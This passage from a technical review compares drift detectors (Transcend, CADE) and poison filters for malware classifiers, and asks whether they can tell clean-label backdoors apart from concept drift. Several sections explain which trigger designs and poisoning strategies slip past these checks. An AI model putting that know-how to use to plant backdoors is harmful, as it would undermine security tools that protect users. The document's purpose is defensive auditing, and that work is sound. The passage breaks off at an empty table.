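The analyst could start by disassembling several of the legitimate files that have the feature and finding the code that produces it. If the feature comes from a real library, the files usually also contain the library's other functions and text strings, often in different versions across files, and the programs call the library. A trigger may consist of a few API calls or header values without the rest of the library that normally supplies them.

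Evidence from outside the feed is more valuable. A genuine library, packer or compiler normally has a publisher, a release date and other users. Concept drift becomes much more likely if the tool was released shortly before the feature first appeared and the feature also occurs in recent files obtained directly from established publishers. The analyst can also check how the feature spread. Ordinary adoption should reach many developers over months, while a planted batch may come from a few signers within days, although a patient attacker could imitate the slower pattern.

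To find out whether those files caused the weakness, the analyst tests the feature as a trigger on archived malware, then retrains without the files that carry it and repeats the test. If the weakness disappears, the files were responsible. As a control, the analyst removes the same number of other legitimate files instead. The analyst can also add the features of a well-known library to the same malware. If this hides just as much malware, the detector has a general weakness to goodware features, and the suspect feature is not unusual.

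*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes matching a file's important features to documented malicious behaviour. This would probably not help distinguish poisoning from drift, because neither a harmless library nor a harmless trigger has to match anything malicious. Alharbi and Syed also warn that attackers can manipulate explanations, so the analyst should confirm any conclusion drawn from attributions by changing the files and rerunning the model.

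Searching for malware with the same combination of features can add evidence, especially if the search includes files that antivirus products detected only later. One match proves little, because malware authors use popular libraries too. The combination would be much harder to explain as drift if it appeared in unrelated goodware for a few weeks and then in a single malware family, and no known library accounted for it.

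The hardest case is one that Shapira and colleagues raised, a poisoned shared library. The publisher, the release date and the gradual spread would all look innocent, so the analyst would have to examine the library's history to find out who added the code and whether it has any use.

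## How Transcend and CADE decide that a sample has drifted

Besides using attributions to see what changed inside a model, an auditor can use a drift detector to measure how far each new file lies from the old model's training data. The two best-known drift detectors for malware are *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) and *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021). Neither needs labels for the new files, which are the least settled labels. Both flag files that a classifier seems likely to get wrong, so that an analyst can examine them before anyone relies on the classifier's verdict.

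### Ranking a file within its class

Transcend runs alongside an existing classifier. It needs a nonconformity measure, a function that scores how different a new sample is from a given set of earlier samples. Most classifiers already produce a suitable number. For a random forest, it can be the share of trees that vote against the forest's verdict. For Drebin, which separates malware from goodware with a linear boundary, it can be the negative distance from that boundary, so that a file near the boundary counts as more unusual than one far from it.

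A raw distance means little by itself. Transcend turns it into a p-value, the share of a class that is at least as unusual as the new sample:

p = (samples in the class whose nonconformity score equals or exceeds the new sample's) / (all samples in the class)

Suppose the goodware class has ten apps, at distances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.7 from the boundary. The detector classifies a new app as goodware at a distance of 0.6. Only the apps at 0.3 and 0.5 are at least as unusual, so the p-value is 2/10, or 0.2. A new app at 0.1 would have a p-value of 0, and one at 3.0 would have a p-value of 1. The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so p-values from very different classifiers are on the same scale from 0 to 1.

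Transcend calculates a p-value for every class. Credibility is the p-value for the class the detector chose, which is 0.2 in the example. Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. In the version that Yang, Lie and Papernot describe, distances on the wrong side of the boundary are negative, so the new app's distance for the malware class is −0.6. If one of ten known malware samples is farther into the goodware side, the app's p-value for malware is 0.1 and its confidence is 0.9.

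A sample with low credibility and high confidence resembles no known class, as is likely for a file from a new malware family. A sample with high credibility and low confidence resembles more than one class. Ordinary class probabilities can't represent the first case because they must add up to 1. A detector with two classes must give one of them a probability of at least 0.5, however strange the file, whereas both p-values can be close to zero.

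The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee assumes that the samples are exchangeable and that every new sample belongs to a class in the training data. A sample with a low p-value for every class would leave the set empty, which should rarely happen if both assumptions hold. *Transcending Transcend* argues that Transcend works because it treats low credibility as a sign that an assumption has failed. A new malware family violates the assumption about classes, and either ordinary drift or a planted batch violates exchangeability.

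### Thresholds, and the cost of setting them

Transcend rejects a verdict when its credibility falls below the threshold for that class. With a goodware threshold of 0.25, Transcend would reject the verdict on the app in the example, and with 0.15 it would accept it.

To choose the thresholds, the original tool holds out one training sample, retrains the classifier on the rest, classifies the held-out sample and calculates its p-value. It repeats this for every training sample. Because these samples are labelled, the tool can then search for thresholds that keep the right verdicts and reject the wrong ones. The user sets the goal, such as the highest F1 on the kept verdicts while rejecting less than 15% of samples.

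Retraining once per sample is slow. *Transcending Transcend* estimates that it would take 1.9 years of processor time on an Android collection for which a single training run takes ten minutes. Jordaney's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* (2019), reports 18 days on a desktop computer for about 129,000 apps.

*Transcending Transcend*, whose final version appeared in 2022, introduced Transcendent, a revised tool that offers three ways to calibrate with less computation. The table compares them on Android apps. AUT here is the monthly F1 averaged over four years, and it was between 0.44 and 0.48 without rejection.

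| Version | How it obtains p-values for calibration | Processor time | AUT, kept verdicts | AUT, rejected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transcend | Retrains once for every training sample | 1.9 years (estimate) | not run | not run |
| Approximate | Removes a tenth of the training data at a time, so it retrains ten times | 46 hours | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Inductive | Sets one part of the data aside for calibration and trains once on the rest | 11.5 hours | 0.76 | 0.00 |
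| Cross-conformal | Runs ten inductive versions on different splits, and the majority decides | about 36 hours | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The inductive version is the fastest, but its quality depends on which samples are in the calibration part. Adding a threshold on confidence raised its AUT for kept verdicts from 0.76 to 0.89 and made little difference to the other two versions. The cross-conformal version can finish as quickly as the inductive one if its ten parts run in parallel. Transcendent also tests 10,000 random combinations of thresholds instead of all 1,317,520, and finds equally good ones.

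The original method was feasible on a tenth of a Windows training set. On the verdicts kept over seven months, the original and approximate versions both scored 0.97, the inductive version 0.94 and the cross-conformal version 1.00. The shortcuts seem to lose little, at least on a set that small.

### What Transcend caught

Jordaney's thesis reports Transcend's two main tests. The first took a Drebin classifier trained on apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on 9,000 apps, half of them malware, from a second collection, Marvin, dated 2010 to 2014. Without rejection, the classifier missed 2,890 of the 4,500 malicious apps. With thresholds, Transcend rejected 241 legitimate apps and 2,386 malicious apps that the classifier had missed. Among the remaining apps, the classifier caught 76% of the malware, up from 36%, and 89% of its "goodware" verdicts were right, up from 61%.

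The classifier had also labeled all 241 rejected legitimate apps correctly, so Transcend gave an analyst roughly one of these to review for every ten malicious apps the classifier had missed. After retraining on the rejected apps with correct labels, the classifier caught 94% of the malware in a new batch from Marvin.

The second test used Windows malware from a public competition. Jordaney trained a classifier on seven families and then gave it files from an eighth, *Tracur*. The classifier could only choose among the seven families, and it assigned most of the files to *Vundo*. Some of its probabilities for these wrong answers exceeded 0.5, but the p-values were close to zero for all seven families.

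*Transcending Transcend* criticises the 2017 Android test because joining two collections exaggerates drift. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, was 697 between the training and test malware in that experiment, but averaged 190 in a single archive sampled over five years. The 2017 test also broke two of the rules for time-aware evaluation, because its periods overlapped and half of its apps were malware.

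Transcendent split about 259,000 AndroZoo apps by date, as in the *TESSERACT* study, using 2014 for training and calibration and the next four years for testing. With its approximate and inductive versions, F1 on the verdicts it kept stayed above 0.8 for two years, about twice as long as for the classifier alone. Rejecting on the classifier's own probabilities helped much less, with an AUT of about 0.53 at best. The rejection rate began near the 15% target and rose each year. Rejections averaged about 26 apps a day, or roughly 38,600 over the four years.

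The F1 scores of zero for rejected verdicts show only that the rejected apps included no correctly detected malware, because F1 ignores goodware that a classifier correctly passes. *Transcending Transcend* takes the zeros to mean that the classifier would have been wrong about every rejected app, but an unknown number of legitimate apps with correct verdicts may have been among them, as in the 2017 test. Those legitimate apps are the ones that would interest an auditor looking for clean-label poisoning. The share of goodware that Transcendent rejected stayed fairly stable over the four years, so a sudden rise would be worth investigating.

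Transcendent also worked on other file types. Among Windows programs from 2017, a surge of unfamiliar malware appeared in the sixth month, and Transcendent rejected more files without letting through more errors. On PDF files from five weeks in 2012, where there was little drift, the verdicts it kept reached an F1 of 1.0.

### How CADE learns a distance

Yang and colleagues object that Transcend is only as good as the dissimilarity score chosen for it, and that distances lose their meaning when files have thousands of sparse features. CADE (Contrastive Autoencoder for Drifting detection and Explanation) learns its own distance from the labelled training data.

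An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a sample into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the sample from that code. CADE's encoder reduced Android apps with 1,340 features to codes of seven numbers. Training minimises

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · average of [(1 − y)·d² + y·max(0, m − d)²].

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between a sample x and its rebuilt version x̂. Minimizing it makes the code retain what matters about the sample. The second is the contrastive loss, which applies to pairs of samples. In this term, d is the distance between the two codes, and y is 0 if the samples belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. The constant λ sets the term's weight, and m is the distance beyond which the loss stops pushing samples of different classes apart. The main tests used λ = 0.1 and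 m = 10.

For two samples of the same class at a distance of 3, the contrastive term is 9, so training pulls them together. For two samples of different classes at the same distance, the term is 49, so training pushes them apart. The term is zero for samples of different classes that are 10 or more apart. After training, each class should form a tight group of codes, and a sample unlike any class should fall outside all the groups.

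### CADE's score

To score new files, CADE does the following:

1. It encodes every training sample and averages the codes of each class to get the class's centre, or centroid.
2. For each class, it measures the distance from every training sample to the centroid and takes the median, d̃.
3. It finds how far each of those distances lies from d̃, takes the median of these gaps and multiplies it by 1.4826. The result is the median absolute deviation, MAD. The multiplier makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.
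4. It encodes the new file, measures its distance d to the centroid and calculates A = |d − d̃| / MAD for each class. The lowest A is the file's score.

A file with a score above 3.5 counts as drifting. The median is useful because a few extreme samples hardly move it. Each class also gets a limit that suits its own spread.

If a malware class has seven samples at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1 from their centroid, the median distance is 1.5. The samples differ from that median by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The median of these differences is 0.3, which gives a MAD of 0.445 after multiplying by the standard factor of 1.4826. A new file at a distance of 3.5 gets A = 2.0/0.445, or about 4.5, which is too far from the centroid for the file to fit the malware class.

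Goodware is more varied, so suppose its median distance is 2.5 and its MAD is 1.2. If the same file lies 6.0 from the goodware centroid, A is 3.5/1.2, or 2.9. The lowest score is now below 3.5, so CADE treats the file as familiar. It would flag the file only if it were more than 6.7 from the goodware centroid, whereas the limit for malware is about 3.1. A more varied class therefore lets more unusual files go unflagged, including planted ones.

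Yang, Lie and Papernot later describe a version of the score that divides by the median distance instead of the median gap. This version would give the example file a score of 0.9 for malware instead of 4.5, so an auditor should check which formula a tool uses before applying the threshold of 3.5.

CADE then ranks the flagged files by their distance to the nearest centroid, so that analysts can start with the strangest.

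### Naming the features responsible

For each flagged file, CADE also lists the features that make it unusual. It finds the training sample closest to the centroid of the nearest class. It then searches for a set of features such that replacing the file's values with that sample's brings the file's encoding as close as possible to the centroid. A penalty on the number of features keeps the list short.

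In one test, the unseen family was *FakeDoc*, Android malware that signs victims up for paid text-message services. CADE selected an average of about 45 of more than 1,000 features. Replacing them cut the distance to the nearest centroid from 5.36 to 0.07, while replacing the same number of random features gave a distance of 5.42. For one *FakeDoc* app, whose nearest known family was *GingerMaster*, the selected features included permissions to read, write and send text messages, consistent with analysts' descriptions of the family. The method did less well on network traffic, where the distance fell from 11.7 to 2.3 and only 1.4% of the altered samples ended up within the limits of a known class.

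The features CADE lists describe a file but don't explain why it changed. When Yang and colleagues tried CADE on the Windows banking trojan *Tinba*, the features included traces of the packer UPX and a setting that 64-bit compilers switch on by default, both of which come from ordinary build tools. CADE's explanations are meant to help analysts find the cause of drift. The CADE paper mentions attacker mutation, ordinary changes in behaviour and unknown system bugs as possible causes, but not poisoning.

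### What CADE caught

Yang and colleagues tested CADE mainly by hiding one class during training and counting how many of its samples the tool flagged. For Android malware, they used 3,317 apps from eight families and hid each family in turn. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend and 0.72 for an autoencoder without the contrastive loss. On network traffic with three kinds of attack, CADE scored 0.96, Transcend 0.65 and the autoencoder 0.74.

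*Transcending Transcend* argues that this comparison is unfair to Transcend because it used an arbitrary nonconformity measure and left out the threshold search. The CADE experiments set Transcend's threshold to a p-value of 1.0, so only its ranking of files affected the results. CADE's results depended on its settings. On the network data, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.67 when λ was 0.01 instead of 0.1, and to 0.72 when m was 5 instead of 10. The Android results varied less, and moving CADE's threshold between 2.0 and 3.5 made almost no difference on either dataset.

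With the security company Blue Hexagon, the team also tested CADE on 20,613 malicious Windows files from 395 families, collected between August 2019 and February 2020. After training on the ten largest families, CADE found files from 153 of 160 unseen families, with an F1 of 0.95. With 15 training families, the F1 fell to 0.87, against 0.76 for Transcend. Most of the false positives were new variants of known families, which an analyst might want to see anyway because they had drifted further than some new families.

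The classes in the Blue Hexagon test and the main Android test were all malware families. Goodware appeared in only one Android experiment, in which the team trained a malware detector on Drebin's data, then retrained it with 150 correctly labelled Marvin apps picked by CADE. The detector's F1 on other Marvin apps rose from 0.70 to 0.92, while 150 apps chosen by Transcend raised it only to 0.74. This result supports using CADE to choose apps to label, but it gives little evidence of how well CADE recognises odd goodware, such as clean-label poison.

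### Distance from a boundary and distance from a centre

Transcend's usual measure for Drebin depends only on a file's distance from the decision boundary. Suppose a detector has two features, with goodware clustered around (−2, 0), malware around (2, 0), and a vertical boundary midway between them. A new file at (−2, 9) is as far from the boundary as typical goodware, so its credibility is ordinary, although nothing in the training data looks like it. CADE would probably flag the file because it is nine units from the goodware centroid. A file at (−0.3, 0) has low credibility because it lies next to the boundary, but its distance of 1.7 from CADE's goodware centroid is unremarkable.

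Distance from the boundary measures how close the detector came to giving the other verdict, so it is good at predicting errors on files that are drifting towards the other class. Distance from the centre measures how much a file differs from a class in any direction that the encoder preserves. But CADE's encoder is separate from the malware detector, so CADE can flag a file for differences that don't affect the detector's verdict. It can also miss a change in a feature that the detector relies on if the encoder has compressed that feature away.

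An engineer can combine the two approaches because Transcend accepts any nonconformity measure, including distance from a class centre. *Transcending Transcend* suggests that representations like CADE's could provide better measures than those now in use.

Both tools use only the features in the vendor's list. In the Android test, Yang and colleagues fixed that list from the training data and cut it from 7,218 features to 1,340 by dropping those that hardly varied. A string or API call that first appears in the new batch doesn't affect either score, or the malware detector itself, until the vendor updates the list.

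### Unfamiliar does not mean hostile

Transcend and CADE both compute their scores from the new file's features, the labelled training data and a trained model. Neither score uses information about who made the file or why, so an honest developer's file and an attacker's file with the same features get the same Transcend p-value and the same CADE score. CADE failed to separate poisoned apps from drifted ones in an experiment that mixed the two.

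The table shows what the formulas imply for files in a new batch when the vendor trained both tools on clean data. These are deductions, not test results.

| New file | Transcend, using boundary distance | CADE |
|---|---|---|
| Malware from a known family, falsely labelled goodware | Not flagged, because the detector recognises it | Not flagged, because it lies near the malware centroid |
| Goodware carrying a trigger of rare values | Flagged only if the trigger moves it towards the boundary | Probably flagged, if the encoder preserves those values |
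| Goodware carrying a trigger of values common in goodware | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Honest goodware from a new compiler | Flagged only if the compiler's traces move it towards the boundary | Probably flagged, if the encoder preserves those traces |

The tools cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth. The third row fits the triggers that Severi and colleagues built from features typical of goodware. Such a trigger moves a legitimate file further from the boundary, which raises its credibility.

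An auditor can partly remedy the problem in the first row by calculating the score for the label that came with a new file, which both tools normally ignore. A malicious app deep on the malware side of the boundary has a goodware p-value of zero or close to it. If the app is labeled "goodware", the p-value conflicts with the label, and the auditor should check whether an antivirus engine made an honest mistake.

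The base-rate problem applies to single files as well as to whole updates. If a batch of 10,000 files contains 10 planted ones and the tool rejects 1,500 files, including all 10, then 1 rejected file in 150 is planted. CADE's ranking helps only if the planted files are more unusual than the new families and variants that arrived in the same month, and a careful attacker would try to make them less unusual.

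### When the detector itself learns from poisoned data

CADE assumes that its training set contains no mislabelled or poisoned samples, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation. Transcend needs the same assumption because it measures how unusual a sample is relative to the training data. A vendor that retrains its malware detector each cycle will normally retrain the drift detector too, and any planted files then become part of the data that later samples are compared against.

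Poisoning affects Transcend most seriously through the detector's boundary, because Transcend computes credibility from distances to it. Suppose a malicious app lies 1.5 inside the malware side and the retrained detector has a backdoor. Adding the trigger might shift the app by 3.5 towards goodware, leaving it 2.0 inside the goodware side. Eight of the ten goodware apps from the first example are closer to the boundary than that, so the app's credibility is 0.8. The detector's verdict is wrong, but Transcend rates it as very reliable. A stronger backdoor would raise the credibility further.

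The planted files also join the goodware class that Transcend uses for ranking, but this matters less. If they make up 1% of the class, they can raise another file's p-value by at most about 0.01. Wrong labels can also distort the thresholds. When the classifier correctly identifies a planted file as malware but the file is labeled goodware, calibration counts a confident, correct verdict as an error. The search may then set the malware threshold so high that Transcend rejects good verdicts.

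Small amounts of poison barely affect CADE's centroids and medians. If 1% of the goodware is planted, all of it 8 units from the centroid in the same direction, the centroid moves by only 0.08 and the median distance hardly changes. The encoder is a greater worry because its contrastive loss pulls all goodware together, including planted files, which favors a code in which the trigger looks normal for goodware. This effect probably shrinks with less poison. At 1%, about 2 in 100 pairs of goodware samples include a planted file, but at the 0.01% that was enough for Tian and colleagues, only about 2 in 10,000 do. An attack that small might create a backdoor in the malware detector and leave CADE's encoder almost unchanged.

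Malware from a known family with a small trigger added should still lie close to the malware centroid, so CADE won't flag it as drifting. But CADE also reports the nearest class, so an auditor can check for files that are nearest to malware but that the detector labels goodware. Ordinary evasion and errors cause the same mismatch. The check also fails once the encoder has learned to associate the trigger with goodware. Yang, Lie and Papernot have studied attacks aimed at the malware detector and the drift detector together.

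A drift detector's reference data can become unreliable even without an attacker. *Transcending Transcend* tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that compares each new app with a small store of earlier ones and then retrains on its own predicted labels. In every test period, its drift check rejected more correct verdicts than it kept. Its accuracy held up until the last four months of a two-year test, then fell as wrong labels made the models worse and the worse models produced more wrong labels. The researchers suspect that the store was too small to represent the apps in circulation.

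To avoid depending on the new data, a vendor can keep the previous cycle's drift detector and score each new batch with both versions. Files that only the old version flags are those that retraining has taught the detector to accept. They would include planted files, if the old version flagged them, but also files from every new compiler, library and malware family that the vendor wanted its detector to learn. The old version also becomes less useful with age. Transcendent's rejections rose every year when nobody recalibrated it, so an old version flags more and more natural files along with any planted ones.

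## Experiments that mix poisoned samples with drifted ones

Transcend and CADE measure how unfamiliar a file is, but an auditor cannot tell from that whether someone planted it. A more direct approach is to test poisoned and drifted samples in the same experiment and look for a measurement that differs between them. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* with a network traffic classifier and an Android malware detector, both of which they had backdoored.

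Their test relies on the fact that when malware carries a backdoor trigger, a few features outweigh all the evidence that the sample is malicious. Altering those features should break the trigger and return the verdict to "malware". An unfamiliar sample without a trigger has no such dominant features, so the same alterations should change the model's output less. Yudin and colleagues therefore expected the output to change most for poisoned samples, less for drifted ones, and least for familiar ones.

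### The noise test

The test uses the model's logit for the malware class, which is the raw score a neural network produces before converting it into a probability. For each sample, it works as follows:

1. Record the malware logit of the unaltered sample.
2. Rank the features by importance, using SHAP values, and choose how many of the top ones to alter. This number is the noise level.
3. Replace the values of those features with the values from a randomly chosen training sample.
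4. Repeat step 3 many times and average the resulting malware logits.
5. Calculate how far the average lies from the original logit, as a percentage of the original and ignoring the sign.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at other noise levels. A sample whose change exceeds a chosen threshold counts as poisoned.

Suppose a malicious sample with a trigger has a malware logit of −4, so the model classifies it as benign. If altering 100 features raises the average logit to +5, the change is 9/4, or 225%. For a familiar benign sample whose average logit goes from −4 to −2, the change is 50%.

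The noise level matters. With too little noise the trigger survives, and with too much the output of every sample changes.

### Network traffic

The first experiment used traffic from four ordinary applications (Gmail, Skype, FaceTime and FTP) and four families of botnet malware (HTBot, Shifu, Tinba and Geodo). Yudin and colleagues turned each session into a small greyscale image, with one pixel per byte, and trained an image-recognition network to separate benign from malicious traffic. To simulate drift, they left one application or family out of the training data, then tested the network on it.

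They planted clean-label backdoors using three of the methods from Severi and colleagues. One fills important features with rare values, one fills them with common values, and one chooses features and values together so that a real sample could carry the trigger. The trigger occupied 100 bytes and appeared in 5% of the benign training sessions. They used Gmail, Skype, Shifu and Tinba in turn as the missing class, and kept only the models whose backdoor worked on more than 75% of attempts. The eight models that passed classified 97.2% to 99.5% of clean sessions correctly, and their backdoors worked on 77% to 86% of attempts.

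Yudin and colleagues added noise by replacing feature values with values from malicious training samples. They altered each session 100 times at each noise level and averaged the results over 50 sessions. In the model trained without Gmail and with a trigger of rare values, altering 100 features changed the malware logit by about 225% for poisoned sessions, 150% for Gmail sessions, and between 25% and 75% for the classes in the training data.

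When Tinba was the missing class, poisoned sessions still moved most at noise levels above 100, but Tinba sessions moved no more than familiar ones. Yudin and colleagues suggest this is because Gmail sessions form their own cluster, while Tinba sessions are scattered among the other classes. *FARM* found a similar difference between malware families. Its drift detector flagged 84% of samples from families it had never seen, but only 20% of those from the family *vobfus*, which resembles known families.

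The Tinba result is only a minor concern for an auditor looking for poison, since a drifted sample that behaves like a familiar one will not raise a false alarm. The Gmail result is a bigger problem because the missing class that looked most unfamiliar also came closest to the poisoned sessions. The noise test is therefore most likely to go wrong on the samples that a drift detector is most likely to flag.

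### Whether the threshold spares drifted traffic

To set the threshold, Yudin and colleagues subtracted the highest false positive rate in any clean class from the detection rate. The difference was greatest at a threshold of about 140% to 160%. Gmail sessions changed by about 150% on average, so if their values spread evenly around that average, the test would label about half of them as poisoned.

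The definition does not make clear whether the missing class counts as a clean class. This seems to have had little effect on the choice of threshold, at least for the Gmail model. If all groups had the same spread, the best threshold for separating poisoned sessions (225%) from the highest familiar class (75%) would be their midpoint, 150%. The best threshold for separating poisoned sessions from Gmail would be about 188%. This evidence is only indirect, because the spreads may differ and the reported range covers all eight models.

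The difference between the averages is statistically significant, but it doesn't reliably show which group a single session belongs to. Suppose the changes in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 100 percentage points. With 50 sessions in each group, the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages would be about 197% to 253% and 122% to 178%, which do not overlap. Yet a threshold at 188%, midway between the averages, would still misclassify about 35% of the sessions in each group. An auditor has to decide about single files, so the overlap between the groups matters more than the gap between their averages.

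Percentage changes can also be misleading. A sample whose logit goes from −1 to +1.5 has changed by 250%, more than the poisoned sample in the first example, although its logit moved by only 2.5 instead of 9. Drifted files often lie near the boundary between the classes, where the logit may be close to zero, so they could show large percentage changes without any trigger. The absolute change might be a safer measure for them.

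### An earlier filter that failed on drift

Yudin and colleagues also tested DUBIOUS (Detecting Unknown Backdoored Input by Observing Unusual Signatures), an earlier filter introduced by Yudin and Izmailov (2023). It too adds noise at several levels, but it collects several statistics on the model's decisions into a "signature" for each sample. It rejects a new sample whose signature is an outlier among the stored signatures of samples known to be clean.

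On the botnet data, DUBIOUS caught 96% of the poisoned samples but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly because it rejected benign traffic. If half the test samples were poisoned, it must have rejected about 60% of the clean ones. When Yudin and colleagues tested it on Gmail sessions that the model had never seen, the error rate rose to 72%, which is worse than random guessing, and errors were about equally common for clean and poisoned samples.

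The failure on clean Gmail sessions makes sense because the stored signatures came from familiar traffic, and an unfamiliar application can look like an outlier even without a trigger. A poison filter tested only on data without drift may therefore be of little use on a real feed. The failure does not show how much better the newer test is, because Yudin and colleagues scored that test by detection rate minus maximum false positive rate, not by error rate.

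### Android apps

The second experiment is closer to how vendors detect malware in practice. Yudin and colleagues took 152,188 apps from AndroZoo, dated January 2015 to October 2016, and counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as goodware if none did. They reduced Drebin's features to the 10,000 most important and trained a neural network with three hidden layers. Their drifted samples were malware from very small families, which they kept out of the training data. One version left out families with about ten samples or fewer, and the other only families with a single sample.

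The triggers had 30 features, and the poisoning rate was 2%. The four models correctly classified 98.4% to 99.99% of ordinary test apps but did little better than guessing on the drifted apps. Their backdoors worked on 59% to 73% of attempts, so none would have passed the 75% cut-off in the network experiment.

Since all the drifted apps were malware, Yudin and colleagues now took replacement values from goodware. They altered each app 10,000 times at each noise level, changing up to 400 features. The malware logit moved most for poisoned apps and next most for drifted ones, and in both groups it moved much more than for ordinary test apps. They conclude that the approach carries over to Android. But they give no threshold or detection rate for these apps, so the only evidence that the test separates poisoned from drifted malware is that the logit moved more for the poisoned apps.

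For comparison, the researchers trained CADE on the same data and plotted its encoder's code for each app. The largest families formed distinct clusters, but many small ones had no clear structure, and both drifted and poisoned apps were spread over most of the space. No limit on the distance to a class centre could have isolated either group reliably, which is consistent with CADE's formula. However, the test was hard for CADE because the drifted malware came only from tiny families. The evidence is also a plot, without an error count.

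Yudin and colleagues also used different replacement values in the two experiments, malicious ones for the traffic and benign ones for the apps. They explain that they chose benign values for the apps because the drifted apps were all malware. This would trouble an auditor, because a vendor does not know in advance which class an unfamiliar file belongs to. The vendor could run the test with both kinds of values, but would then need more than one threshold and a rule for combining the results.

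### What counted as drift

In both experiments, the drifted samples came from a class that the model had not seen in training. Yudin and colleagues did not divide the data by date, so a "drifted" Android app could be older than the apps in the training set. An unseen class is a fair imitation of a new malware family but a poor one of other kinds of drift, including the packed or evolved versions of known families that Kalný and colleagues treat as a separate cause. The Android experiment also contained no drifted goodware, so it did not test whether a benign app built with a new library, the case that most resembles a clean-label backdoor, would be wrongly flagged as poisoned.

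The network models also tended to classify the missing classes correctly. An auditor usually investigates because a new model has made mistakes, so the drifted files that matter are the ones it misclassifies. Yudin and colleagues argue that drifted samples should resist noise because they lie far from the decision boundary, even when the verdict is wrong. That may hold for a malicious file that closely resembles goodware, but the verdict on a file that only just crossed the boundary should flip back easily, as it does for a poisoned file.

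Evasive malware is likely to behave this way. Yudin and colleagues motivate their test with earlier findings that both evasive and poisoned samples produce more varied outputs than legitimate data when a model changes. An attacker who edits a file until the current detector passes it usually has no reason to edit it further, so noise may undo the edits and restore the "malware" verdict even though nobody poisoned the training data. If so, the noise test would separate fragile verdicts from stable ones, and would group evasion, which counts as drift here, with poisoning.

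### Poisoning that the noise test would miss

The test assumes that the model already contains a backdoor. This is a sensible worst case for a company filtering incoming files, but an auditor wants to know whether the latest retraining cycle created one. The test is designed to catch malicious samples that carry the trigger, and these may not arrive until long after the backdoor was planted.

Adding noise to a file planted in a clean-label attack should move its logit about as much as it does for other goodware. The noise breaks the trigger, but the rest of the file still supports the verdict "goodware". An auditor who ran the noise test on a retraining batch would therefore probably miss the poison.

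The test may be more useful on negative flips, here malware that only the new model misses. A large change under noise would suggest that a few features caused the flip, although ordinary flips near the boundary would also produce large changes. The auditor could then try those features as a trigger on other malware. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

Yudin and colleagues describe Jigsaw Puzzle, a family-specific backdoor, but did not include it in their experiments. In principle, noise should still break the trigger on the attacker's own malware. But the trigger does nothing on other families, so its features may rank low when SHAP values are averaged over many samples. Adding noise to the highest-ranked features could then leave the trigger intact. Ranking the features separately for each file would help, but would require many more SHAP calculations.

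The test would probably not single out label-flip poisoning, which has no trigger for noise to break. If a vendor trains on a malware family labeled "goodware", the model treats the family's normal features as evidence of goodware, so new members of the family should react to noise much as legitimate programs do. If someone flips labels at random, the model may become less certain about everything, and noise would then change its output more for clean, drifted and poisoned samples alike.

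### Planted instances and planted concepts

Poisoning can have aims other than planting a backdoor. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) studied attackers who imitate drift so that a system learns the wrong thing. In their setting, samples arrive continuously, and when a drift detector signals a change, a classifier trained on recent data replaces the old one. An attacker can make such a system adapt when nothing has changed, slow its adaptation to a real change, or waste the labelling budget by sending samples that look new enough to need an expert's label.

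They distinguish two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker plants single samples with wrong labels or altered features. These usually do not trigger a drift alarm, but they can hinder the classifier's response to real drift. In a concept-based attack, the planted samples form a coherent group, like a new class or variant. The group can set off a false alarm, and filters for noise and outliers may miss it because its members resemble one another. This attack requires much more knowledge of the real data than an instance-based one.

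Under this distinction, random label flips in malware training data are instance-based attacks, while a batch of goodware that shares a trigger is closer to a planted concept. Korycki and Krawczyk do not discuss backdoors, though, and they measure harm as a general loss of accuracy.

To tell real drift from drift planted by an attacker, they assume that real drift becomes more common as the stream goes on, whereas attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data. The contamination argument requires an outside assumption of this kind. The assumption would fail against an attacker who plants files steadily for a year. It would also count against small malware families, which may soon disappear and so resemble attacks.

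### A drift detector built to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector around a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of its training data and can rebuild samples from it. The detector processes the stream in batches of 25 to 100 samples:

1. The network rebuilds the features and the label of each sample in the batch. The average difference between the original and rebuilt samples is the reconstruction error.
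2. The detector fits a straight line to the recent reconstruction errors to estimate their trend.
3. A statistical test, the Granger causality test, checks whether the earlier trend helps to predict the new one. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.
4. The network then learns from the batch, so that its description of the data stays current.

Two protections are meant to keep an attacker from corrupting the last step. The first limits the influence of samples with extreme errors when the network updates its weights. The second includes a noise model in the network and switches off inputs that seem to be corrupted. The detector gives planted samples less influence and signals whatever drift it still finds, but it does not report an attack.

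The researchers tried it on 12 data streams, six of them artificial. The six real ones covered protein structure, particle physics (two streams), laboratory sensor readings, network attacks by botnets of household devices, and a well-known collection of network intrusions. None consisted of malware files. The botnet stream, with about 7 million samples, is the closest to malware, but it contains network traffic, as did the first experiment of Yudin and colleagues.

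The instance-based attacks changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the samples at random. The concept-based attacks inserted between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 samples each. In every run, the drift detector controlled the updates of the same kind of decision tree. The experiments compared the new detector with five existing ones, which did not include Transcend or CADE.

The table gives the scores on the two security streams. Higher scores are better, and the ranges cover the five existing detectors. In the last two columns, only 5% to 30% of the samples had labels.

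| Stream and attack | Existing detectors, all labels | New detector, all labels | Existing detectors, few labels | New detector, few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
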